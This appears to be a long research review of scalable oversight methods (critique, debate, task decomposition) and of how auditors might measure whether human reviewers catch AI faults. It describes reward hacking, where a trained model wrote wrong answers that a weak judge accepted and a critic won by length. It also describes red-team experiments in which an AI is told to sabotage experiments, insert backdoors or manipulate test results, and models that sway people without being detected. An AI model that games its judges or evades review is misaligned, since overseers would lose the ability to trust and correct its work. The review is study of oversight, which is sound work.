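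Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model or people working alone. However, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Many participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. That strategy produces complementarity without anyone detecting a mistake, and it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

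### How the methods are meant to expose errors

In a hypothetical example, an AI analyses a medical trial and concludes that a drug works. It has left out 60 of the 400 patients, and most of those 60 quit because of side effects. The judge is not a statistician and would probably not notice the omission.

In **critique**, a model reads the analysis and lists possible flaws. One might be that the trial enrolled 400 patients but the results cover 340. The judge then compares two numbers instead of checking the whole analysis. Critique works if the model finds the real flaw and the judge can tell it from any false ones.

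In **debate**, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The defender might reply that the 60 patients moved away. Its opponent could point to the page of the trial's records that lists side effects as the reason. Each exchange narrows the dispute until the judge can check the point that remains. If developers reward the winner during training, and if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, the debaters should learn that honest arguments win.

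**Task decomposition** splits the question into smaller ones, such as how many patients enrolled, how many appear in the results and why the others left. People or AI assistants answer these separately and combine the answers. The error shows up because the answers are inconsistent. This works only if someone asks why patients left and each smaller question is easier to judge than the original.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier developer using such methods in production, so the evidence comes from experiments.

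### What people add to an AI critic

Early results with AI critics were promising. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. But the experiment compared people with and without critiques, so it doesn't show whether people add anything to what the model finds alone.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI compared human code reviewers, a model trained to criticise code, and people working with that model. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone, but reported fewer problems that didn't exist. So people helped by filtering out false alarms. This is useful because false alarms cause harmful overrides, but it doesn't help catch the bugs the model misses.

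The critic in that study is now several generations old. A stronger one may raise fewer false alarms, which would leave fewer for the person to filter out. More recent experiments have often used AI judges rather than human ones, so it is unclear whether people would still improve on the best critics.

### Debates with human judges

The early debate experiments gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't improve people's accuracy on questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with skilled human debaters who could read a text hidden from the judge, but GPT-4 did not do as well as a debater. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge and found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges that had the same information as the debaters, debate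 was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly.

Two newer studies used human judges who often started with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning AI advisers that could cite scientific sources. In the debate condition, two advisers argued for opposite answers. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was right about half the time.

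*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on little-known scientific topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Across five experiments, the researchers recruited 507 people, about half of whom held a false general belief about their topic.

| | People, debate | People, single adviser | AI judges |
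|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 69.8%, or 78.5% when imitating particular people |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 84% to 93% before any debate |

In both studies, people improved after a debate but not after hearing one adviser, and even the improved group did not outperform AI. People who had seen a debate did about as well as an ordinary AI judge in the study by Rahman and colleagues. In the study by Carro and colleagues, they scored more than 25 points below AI judges that had seen no debate. That gap overstates the human disadvantage, because the researchers deliberately included many people who were initially wrong. Even so, an organisation that wanted right answers to these questions would have done better to ask the AI.

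The result from Carro and colleagues is also less certain than it looks. Their percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates in the main condition, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 67% for final accuracy. The judges' improvement was statistically significant, but their final accuracy may have been no better than guessing. They started about ten points below the group with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. The final nine-point gap between the groups could be due to chance.

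Voting helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Discussing a debate after reading it added nothing, so an organisation with several judges may do better to count their separate votes.

Debate also leaves judges open to manipulation. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to be more accurate, though the samples were small. No kind of reasoning protected judges from the biases the study tested.

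### An unrealistic comparison

Consultancy is a poor baseline because the adviser is wrong half the time, so a judge who always follows it will be right 50% of the time. A debate that brings people to 70% accuracy easily beats consultancy but is still worse than always following an ordinary AI that is right 75% of the time.

Consultancy shows how one persuasive adviser can influence a judge. The figures from Rahman and colleagues can be regrouped by whether the adviser argued for the right answer.

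| Adviser argued for | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because the gains in the first row nearly cancelled the losses in the second. But the second row is what matters for oversight. People could have corrected about three in five of the adviser's errors, but they corrected fewer than two in five after talking to it. The adviser had been told to argue for those wrong answers, so these errors may have been easier or harder to spot than mistakes an AI makes by itself.

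Open consultancy is a more realistic comparison, in which the AI defends the answer it prefers. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test with a modern frontier model in which human judges had done better with a scalable oversight method than with open consultancy. The two newer debate studies do not change that, because both compared debate with an adviser that had been assigned its answer.

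### Checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which people knew that the AI was usually but not always right. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and most participants knew little about the subjects.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

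| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the conversation | 55% |
| People after the conversation, no opposing arguments | 69% |
| People after the conversation, with opposing arguments | 73% |
| AI alone | 75% |

People gained a lot from the AI but would have scored higher by accepting all of its original answers. Across both groups they scored 71%, significantly below the AI. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) ended up with the right answer. The overall score implies that participants also gave the wrong answer on about 100 of the 576 questions the AI had got right, so harmful overrides outnumbered correct ones.

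In 20 of the 72 successes, the person's judgement contributed little, because the model argued for the right answer during the conversation despite having answered wrongly beforehand. In 40, people noticed contradictions in what the model told them or pieced together the right answer by questioning it in several ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that these methods would be less likely to work on an AI that told a consistent lie or was consistently mistaken.

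Opposing arguments made people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong and didn't measurably reduce their accuracy on the others. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the arguments didn't significantly raise overall accuracy. Still, the result somewhat supports debate, which had shown no clear benefit when Jain and colleagues tried it with fact-checkers.

The second study gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial view, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written, which they could look up to check its answer. The AI was again right 75% of the time.

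People who saw only the AI's answer were right 74% of the time, and those who also had the research questions were right 73% of the time. Ten others, who had no AI help, averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with AI help, though another two scored 50% and 58%. The unaided group was tiny and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, but its results suggest that the AI's answer added little to 20 minutes of research.

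Doing research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements and one bad step, and someone who confirms three of the true statements may feel that they have checked the answer. The effect persisted when the researchers offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each right answer.

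This could also happen when nobody shows the reviewer an answer. Someone checking whether an advanced AI is safe can guess that it will claim to be safe, and may already trust it on other subjects. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect, though they did not test it.

The models in both studies are old, and people might do better with more time or questions closer to their own expertise. A stronger AI would be right more often, so people would need to be more accurate to beat it. Its remaining errors might also be harder for a non-expert to find in 20 minutes.

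### When smaller questions are still hard

The research questions in the second study were a simple form of task decomposition. They split the question of whether a translation was right into smaller ones about what each word meant and whether the sentence had another possible reading. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to send a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, those who received the questions did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%). Later participants, who had bonuses and different instructions, showed no such difference.

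Besides bad questions, another obstacle is that decomposition can leave subtasks on which experts still disagree (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026). For example, to decide whether an AI is secretly pursuing its own goals, someone may have to judge how relevant an experiment on a different model is. If they judge wrongly, any conclusion that relies on the experiment may be wrong too. Decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

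Combining the answers is also difficult because they may share a weakness. Suppose five experiments each suggest an AI is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all five will be misleading only once in 100,000 cases. If all five depend on the same doubtful assumption, they could all be misleading one time in ten. A judge who assesses the experiments one by one may never notice the assumption they share.

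Decomposition has worked better when the parts are plain facts, as Xu and colleagues found with questions that needed several look-ups. It failed on their deception cases, where the AI that divided the task often left out the question that mattered.

### How missed errors enter training

Developers use judgements like these to train AI, so an error that a reviewer misses can affect more than one answer. Suppose an AI rater labels 1,000 training examples and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers who correct 37% of the errors leave 63, and reviewers who correct 21% leave 79, about a quarter more.

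The two rates come from Shi and colleagues, one for people without help and one for people who saw three AI-written candidate answers. They are only illustrative here, because those people were answering questions rather than reviewing labels. The calculation also ignores correct labels that reviewers change to wrong ones. Counting these might favour the reviewers with help, because help made people more accurate where the AI was right.

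The number of wrong labels matters less than where they fall. Suppose the 1,000 examples cover ten kinds of question, with 100 of each, and 79 labels are wrong, making the labels 92.1% accurate overall. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, each kind has about eight wrong labels and 92 right ones, and the model can still learn the right behaviour for all ten. If all 79 concern one kind of question, most of the labels for that kind are wrong, and the model learns the wrong behaviour for it.

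Reinforcement learning makes a judge's errors worse when they are concentrated in certain kinds of answers, because the model tries many answers and learns to produce more of whatever scores well. If the judge reliably prefers confident answers that hide a gap in the evidence, for example, the model will learn to give more of them. Errors that are equally likely on any answer slow the model's learning, but the model can't raise its score by exploiting them. Errors that survive human review are likely to be concentrated, because reviewers tend to miss the ones that look right.

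In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker, unchanging Gemini model judged its answer correct. The trained model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while its scores from the judge kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted.

In a second version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which earned a reward for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong. This kept the judge's verdicts in line with the truth for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it according to the true answers. The two-point gain is small, but the model also kept most of its accuracy as training continued, which matters because a developer can't tell when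 to stop training on a task without known answers.

The critic could also exploit the judge. Without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, apparently because long answers swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by capping critiques at 150 words, but the cap also limits how well a critic can explain a subtle error. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with false objections. Debate during training is therefore promising, but only where developers can tell that the critic is winning honestly, which is easy in mathematics because the answers are known.

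### Could AI judges replace people?

AI judges are cheaper than people and often more accurate, so a developer might leave people out of the process. Every leading AI model tested on Carro and colleagues' questions was right at least 84% of the time before it read a debate.

That accuracy is weak evidence about whether the models can oversee a more capable AI, because a judge that already knows the answer doesn't need to work out which debater is right. When Carro and colleagues instructed the AI judges to hold beliefs like those of the human participants, half of them false, the judges' accuracy fell to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised accuracy by seven points for GPT-4o, ten for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about one for two other models, but slightly lowered it for Claude Sonnet 4. It had raised people's accuracy by 16 points. The comparison is rough, because a model instructed to hold a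 belief may not actually hold it, but it gives little reason to assume that an AI judge will respond to debate as a person does.

Using several AI judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-model panel from a set of five strong judges of whether an answer was correct. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge. Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When all the judges were copies of one model, judges in a right minority gave up the right answer more often than judges in a wrong minority adopted it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

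AI judges also tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that wrongly accepted answers made up at least 70% of the judges' mistakes in 14 of 20 test settings. These are the mistakes a model in training can exploit. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors overlapped less with an AI's than another AI's did, so replacing people with AI removes the judges more likely to notice what an AI misses.

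The case for AI judges is weakest where nobody can check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell good AI safety research proposals from weak ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one had scored clearly higher and the researchers felt sure of their judgement.

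| Judge | Agreement with the researchers' preferences |
|---|---|
| Other researchers (estimated) | 77% |
| Best AI model, Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Guessing | 50% |

Almost all the other models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Doing well on those tests evidently doesn't make a model a good judge of safety research.

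The limits of TASTE make the gap less certain. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Baig and colleagues counted the researchers' preference as the right answer and kept only pairs on which people had strong views, so a model that disagreed might occasionally have had the better judgement. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Claude Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions.

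The researchers also found the task hard, agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. Discussion and a focus on confident judgements raised this to 68%, and also requiring a clear difference in scores raised it to 77%. Human judgement on such questions is therefore useful mainly when several experts have time to compare their reasons, which is expensive. For now, AI judges are better suited to tasks where a developer can regularly test them against known answers than to deciding which safety research is sound.

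### What a method has to show

A scalable oversight method should raise overall accuracy without lowering human accuracy on AI errors. Requiring only the first would become more misleading as AI improves. If the AI is right on a share *a* of cases, then:

people's accuracy = *a* × (accuracy where the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy where the AI is wrong)

Suppose a form of help raises people's accuracy from 76% to 84% when the AI is right and lowers it from 37% to 21% when the AI is wrong, which is close to what Shi and colleagues found for the three candidate answers. The table shows what would happen if the same rates held for better AI systems.

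| AI accuracy | People without help | People with help | AI errors people get right, per 1,000 cases, without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 62.4% | 62.0% | 130 | 74 |
| 90% | 72.1% | 77.7% | 37 | 21 |
| 99% | 75.6% | 83.4% | 3.7 | 2.1 |

The help makes almost no difference to overall accuracy with the weakest AI. With the strongest AI, it appears to improve people's judgement by nearly eight points, but people would correct over 40% fewer of the AI's errors. They would also be far less accurate than the AI alone, so the help would not produce complementarity.

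An experiment therefore needs to test people without help, people with help and the AI alone, and to report human accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. It also needs many AI errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 37% to 30%, researchers would need about 700 in each group. If the AI is right 95% of the time, that means about 14,000 ordinary cases per group, so they would probably have to select cases the AI gets wrong or plant errors. Planted errors should include some that an AI has tried to hide, since people who can spot an honest mistake may miss a deliberate one.

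No method has clearly met this standard. Jain and colleagues came closest by combining routing with quotations given to inexperienced fact-checkers. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, opposing arguments made people more accurate where the AI was wrong, but no more accurate than the AI overall. Newer debate experiments show that people can change their minds for the better, but not that they can correct the mistakes of an AI that is usually right.

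## What should audits of frontier AI developers test?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm within the company by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) objected in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the argument relied on human oversight whose effectiveness DeepMind had "asserted, not demonstrated".

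DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. An AI under similar oversight would therefore have to hide its actions as well as the most skilled people could, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini could not. Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph supporting the claim about employees, with no case studies or data. DeepMind also didn't specify who would review the AI's work, what they could block or how quickly they could intervene.

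The claim about employees has well-known counterexamples. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These accidents show that a harmful change can get past ordinary checks even when nobody is trying to hide it, though they don't show how often reviewers miss deliberate sabotage. In DeepMind's own tests, AI models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which gives further reason for doubt.

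DeepMind had acknowledged several of these weaknesses, and Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. But the objection applies to any developer that cites human review as a safeguard. Complying with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act wouldn't answer it, because the article doesn't set a minimum share of faults that reviewers must catch.

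Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers show outside reviewers their logs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that staff applied the controls. These records would establish that oversight took place, but to judge whether it works, an auditor also needs to know how many faults reached the human overseers and how many they caught.

### What the assurance levels measure

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for companies that develop the most capable AI. Auditors at higher levels see more, stay longer and take less on trust. The table shows how they would examine human oversight at each level and roughly what a whole audit would cost.

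| Level | Length | Cost | How auditors examine human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited assurance) | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Read company documents and interview key staff about who is responsible for what |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | $1 million or more | Check release checklists and decision records, and ask staff how they make decisions in practice |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Review major decisions as they happen, with authority to examine any process |
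| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Add unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams |

Auditors at level 1 largely accept the company's own statements, while those at level 4 should be able to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. As of January 2026, they did not think levels 3 and 4 were feasible yet.

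The levels describe how confident auditors can be in their conclusions, whatever those conclusions are about. At level 2, for example, auditors might find that a company followed its release gate, the set of checks a model must pass before release. That finding would confirm that the company carried out the checks, but not that the people involved would have noticed a manipulated test result. Even at level 4, auditors could be almost certain that a person had approved every release and still not know how many faults that person had missed.

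The framework allows auditors to measure this. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own metrics, and warn that it is easy to audit "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". Auditors are especially likely to make this mistake with human oversight, because approvals leave a record and missed faults often don't.

A company may have careful reviewers for its public product but much weaker review of internal tools with broader permissions, so auditors can't assume that a good result for one holds for the other. They should also treat a measured catch rate as out of date once the AI or the reviewers' tools or workload change substantially.

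### Planted sabotage and defects found later

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether oversight works. It proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and how well people still oversee it, and distinguishes a company's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves.

An oversight red-teaming experiment measures a company's capacity to catch sabotage by an AI. Researchers instruct an AI to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate test results in a closed copy of the company's research environment. The company then reports what share of these actions its oversight catches, overall and for each kind of task. The experiment doesn't show whether an AI would attempt sabotage without instructions, and the AI may behave differently in the copy than in the real environment.

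A single detection rate can also hide how little the human reviewers contribute. Suppose the AI makes 100 attempts at sabotage. Automated monitors catch 85, and people catch 3 of the remaining 15. The company can report that its oversight catches 88%, although its reviewers caught only a fifth of the attempts that got past the monitors. An auditor should ask for both the overall rate and the reviewers' rate on the attempts the monitors missed.

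A defect retrospective measures what oversight achieves in real work. The company takes a random sample of AI-generated code, data analyses and monitoring logs. For each item, it records whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. Comparing items that received different levels of review gives some indication of what the review achieved.

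The main difficulty is that nobody knows how many defects remain. Suppose reviewers find 40 defects in 1,000 code changes, and testers and users later find another 20. The reviewers appear to have caught two-thirds, but if 40 more are still undiscovered, they caught only 40%. A company that stopped looking for defects would seem to improve because it would find fewer. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work can also mislead if a company sends its riskiest changes to reviewers.

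An auditor needs both red-teaming experiments and retrospectives. In a red-teaming experiment, the researchers know about every fault they planted, so they can calculate a true catch rate. A retrospective covers real faults, including kinds that nobody thought to plant.

Chan and colleagues also propose experiments that compare people, AI and the two together on research tasks. If the person's role is mainly to oversee the AI, a team that outperforms the AI alone is evidence that the oversight still improves the work. This comparison is half of the test for complementarity, applied to the kind of work the developer does. Another of their metrics is a list of the actions AI may take with and without human approval. The list records only that approval exists, but an auditor could use it to decide where to test.

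### Auditing what staff understand

By August 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work. Anthropic counts a task as led by AI when the AI completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The person could do all of this without being able to explain the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield) therefore proposes that independent auditors test whether staff understand the work they are responsible for.

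The auditors would start by learning the company's systems and methods, then follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases. They would choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a surge in code with few review comments. A contribution is a piece of work for which someone is responsible, such as a new training method, however much of it AI produced. The auditors would study each contribution before telling the people involved that it had been chosen, then call them at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, so they have little time to prepare.

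At the meeting, the auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. Staff may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers. Nobody has to know everything, but at least one staff member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The required depth depends on the subject.

| Subject | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Design, how the software behaves, and the process the team followed | Deep |
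| Key findings and the analysis of results | Good familiarity |
| What happens inside the AI model and why it behaves as it does | Limited, because nobody in the industry fully understands this |

The auditors would grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass would come with a deadline for closing a less important gap. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything and force the company to roll back affected releases. Teams could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal. Individuals would not face discipline, because the threat of it might give them a reason to hide what they don't know.

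The procedure has no track record yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with two auditors and at least 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. They estimate the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the auditors' initial training.

### Reviews continued while comments became rarer

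To see whether human attention is declining, Bodkin and colleagues analysed code changes in 2,135 public software projects from AI developers and other organisations with notable AI work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

| | Early 2024 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code a typical regular contributor submitted per quarter | 6,260 | 17,720 |
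| Changes with no detected AI use that a person reviewed | about 80% | about 80% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, no detected AI use | 4.0 | about 1.8 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, detected AI use | none detected | about 1.4 |

An auditor who checked only whether a person had reviewed each ordinary change would have seen almost no decline, but the number of comments per line fell by more than half. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. The observed rates fell to 46% and 36%, roughly what one would expect if reviewers' total effort had barely grown. This comparison is loose because the code and comment figures cover different groups of contributors.

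People reviewed a much smaller share of changes from accounts that submitted very large numbers of them, often with automated tools. That share fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% by mid-2026. In projects that were active throughout the study, it fell less, to about 40%.

Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers caught fewer faults. The code may have improved, AI tools may have caught problems first, or reviewers may have read carefully and found nothing to mention. Comments also became much rarer on changes with no detected AI use, although some of these probably contained AI-written code that the researchers couldn't identify. Public projects may also differ from work inside a frontier company. The data are a good reason to test how well reviewers catch faults, which comment counts don't measure.

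### Does understanding help people catch faults?

A comprehension audit tests oversight indirectly, so its value depends partly on whether people who understand a contribution are better at catching its faults. There is some reason to think they are. Bodkin and colleagues cite research in which code reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and another study in which participation in code review predicted software quality, measured by defects after release. They also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which using AI to learn a new programming library left developers worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. These abilities may depend on one another, but the experiments don't show that better understanding would have improved debugging.

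Bodkin and colleagues give two invented cases that support different conclusions. In one, a team has built a program that ranks versions of a model and automatically passes the top-ranked one to other teams. The team's leader tells the auditors that the program excludes any test run that stops early. In fact, it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a version that never finished its tests could rank first. The team fails the audit, and the auditors' questions have exposed a real fault.

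In the other case, an engineer notices a six-point swing in one test result, repeats the test under different conditions and reports the second result. The engineer can describe what happened and list possible causes, but can't justify discarding the first result. Bodkin and colleagues call the analysis flawed, but the team still passes. They distinguish errors of scientific judgement from a lack of understanding, and would address such errors with recommendations.

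That distinction keeps the meaning of the grade clear, but it makes a pass weak evidence that the work is sound. People can also explain choices well when an AI made those choices for them. The analysts in Anthropic's deference trial, for example, often justified their methods with the agent's own arguments and might well have passed a comprehension audit.

Auditors could grade teams' understanding of their software, then plant faults in similar work to see whether the teams with better grades catch more of them. Until someone does this, auditors should use comprehension grades mainly to decide which teams to examine more closely. A failing grade is more informative than a passing one, because a team that can't explain how its software behaves will have trouble noticing when it misbehaves.

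### What embedded auditors can see

In late 2026, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, started working with much the same access to Anthropic as the company's own staff, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Brundage and colleagues had counted METR's earlier review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits, and the new access goes well beyond that level.

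The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks. It cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it considers a redaction justified.

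According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI has also committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, but neither its commitment nor Anthropic's includes testing human understanding. Either arrangement could still cover human review, because METR will assess Anthropic's safety practices as well as its models, and the evaluators at OpenAI could ask to examine approval decisions.

Access alone won't show auditors how well a company's reviewers perform. Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. But if the company has never measured how many faults its reviewers miss, even an auditor who can read every file will have to run a test to find out.

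People outside the company may also see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

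Reviewers' overall catch rate should be easier to publish, because it wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. But details of which faults reviewers miss could help someone evade review. Chan and colleagues likewise consider overall detection rates less sensitive than breakdowns that reveal particular methods of attack. An auditor could therefore publish the overall rate and give the details only to the company and its regulators.

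### How many seeded errors are enough?

A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly. The auditor plants errors, lets the reviewers work as usual, and counts how many of those errors they stop.

Suppose reviewers catch each fault with probability *p*, independently of the others. They will then catch all *n* faults with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. To conclude with 95% confidence that the catch rate is above 90%, the auditor needs enough faults that reviewers with a catch rate of exactly 90% would have no more than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

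0.90<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 29, because 0.90<sup>29</sup> is about 0.047. Replacing 0.90 with 0.99 gives 299. An auditor who allows a few misses needs a larger test.

| Catch rate to establish | Errors needed if reviewers miss none | If they miss one | If they miss two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

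The auditor must decide in advance how many errors to include and how many misses to allow. Adding more errors after each miss until the reviewers pass would make a false pass more likely. A small test that allows no misses will fail many good reviewers. Reviewers who catch 95% of errors have only a 23% chance of passing a 29-error test.

Actual catch rates may be far lower. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. A small test can expose a problem that large. If reviewers catch 6 of 29 seeded errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 10% and 40%, so the company can't reasonably rely on them as a last line of defence.

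Measuring what reviewers add to an automated check takes many more seeded errors, because the check will stop most of them before reviewers see them. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment missed 11% of the planted commands. At that rate, an auditor would need to plant about 264 commands to get 29 past the check.

The test also requires many ordinary cases. If one case in 20 contains a seeded error, 29 errors require 580 cases and 299 require 5,980. A reviewer who handles 100 cases a day would need about six working days for the smaller test and 60 for the larger one. Dividing the test among several reviewers would be faster, but the result would describe the group as a whole, and a careless reviewer could go unnoticed.

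Finally, the auditor must count harmful overrides, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The auditor should also report the catch rate for the most serious faults separately.

### What a good score can hide

If a reviewer catches all 299 seeded errors, that supports a catch rate above 99% only for errors like those in the test. A fault that an auditor invents quickly may be easier to spot than one that develops over weeks of an agent's work. Thirty versions of the same bug also amount to little more than one test, because a reviewer who recognises one will probably recognise the others.

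Auditors can check how realistic the seeded errors are by comparing the results with a defect retrospective. If reviewers catch 95% of seeded errors but caught only 60% of the equally serious real defects that have since come to light, the seeded errors were probably too easy. The true gap may be larger, because some real defects that reviewers missed may still be undiscovered.

The auditor could reuse some of the AI's past mistakes and have an AI produce other errors by attempting sabotage, as in the experiments Chan and colleagues propose. The developer shouldn't choose the errors or see them in advance. Brundage and colleagues similarly want secure testing environments that prevent a company from watching an auditor's tests and preparing for them.

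Reviewers who know about the test may work more carefully than usual. Keeping the test entirely secret would be difficult and might damage trust, but the auditor can tell staff that tests happen without revealing when. If seeded errors appear all year, any extra care they produce is part of the company's normal oversight, and the measured catch rate describes that oversight fairly. If an auditor plants errors for only two weeks, the catch rate may fall as soon as the test ends, and the measured rate would then overstate how well normal oversight works.

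The hardest errors to test for are those that no tester can design. Suppose 10% of an AI's serious faults are of a kind nobody has thought to plant, and reviewers catch none of them. Even if reviewers catch 99% of the other faults, their overall catch rate is only 89%. Planting more errors of the familiar kinds, however many, would not reveal this lower rate.

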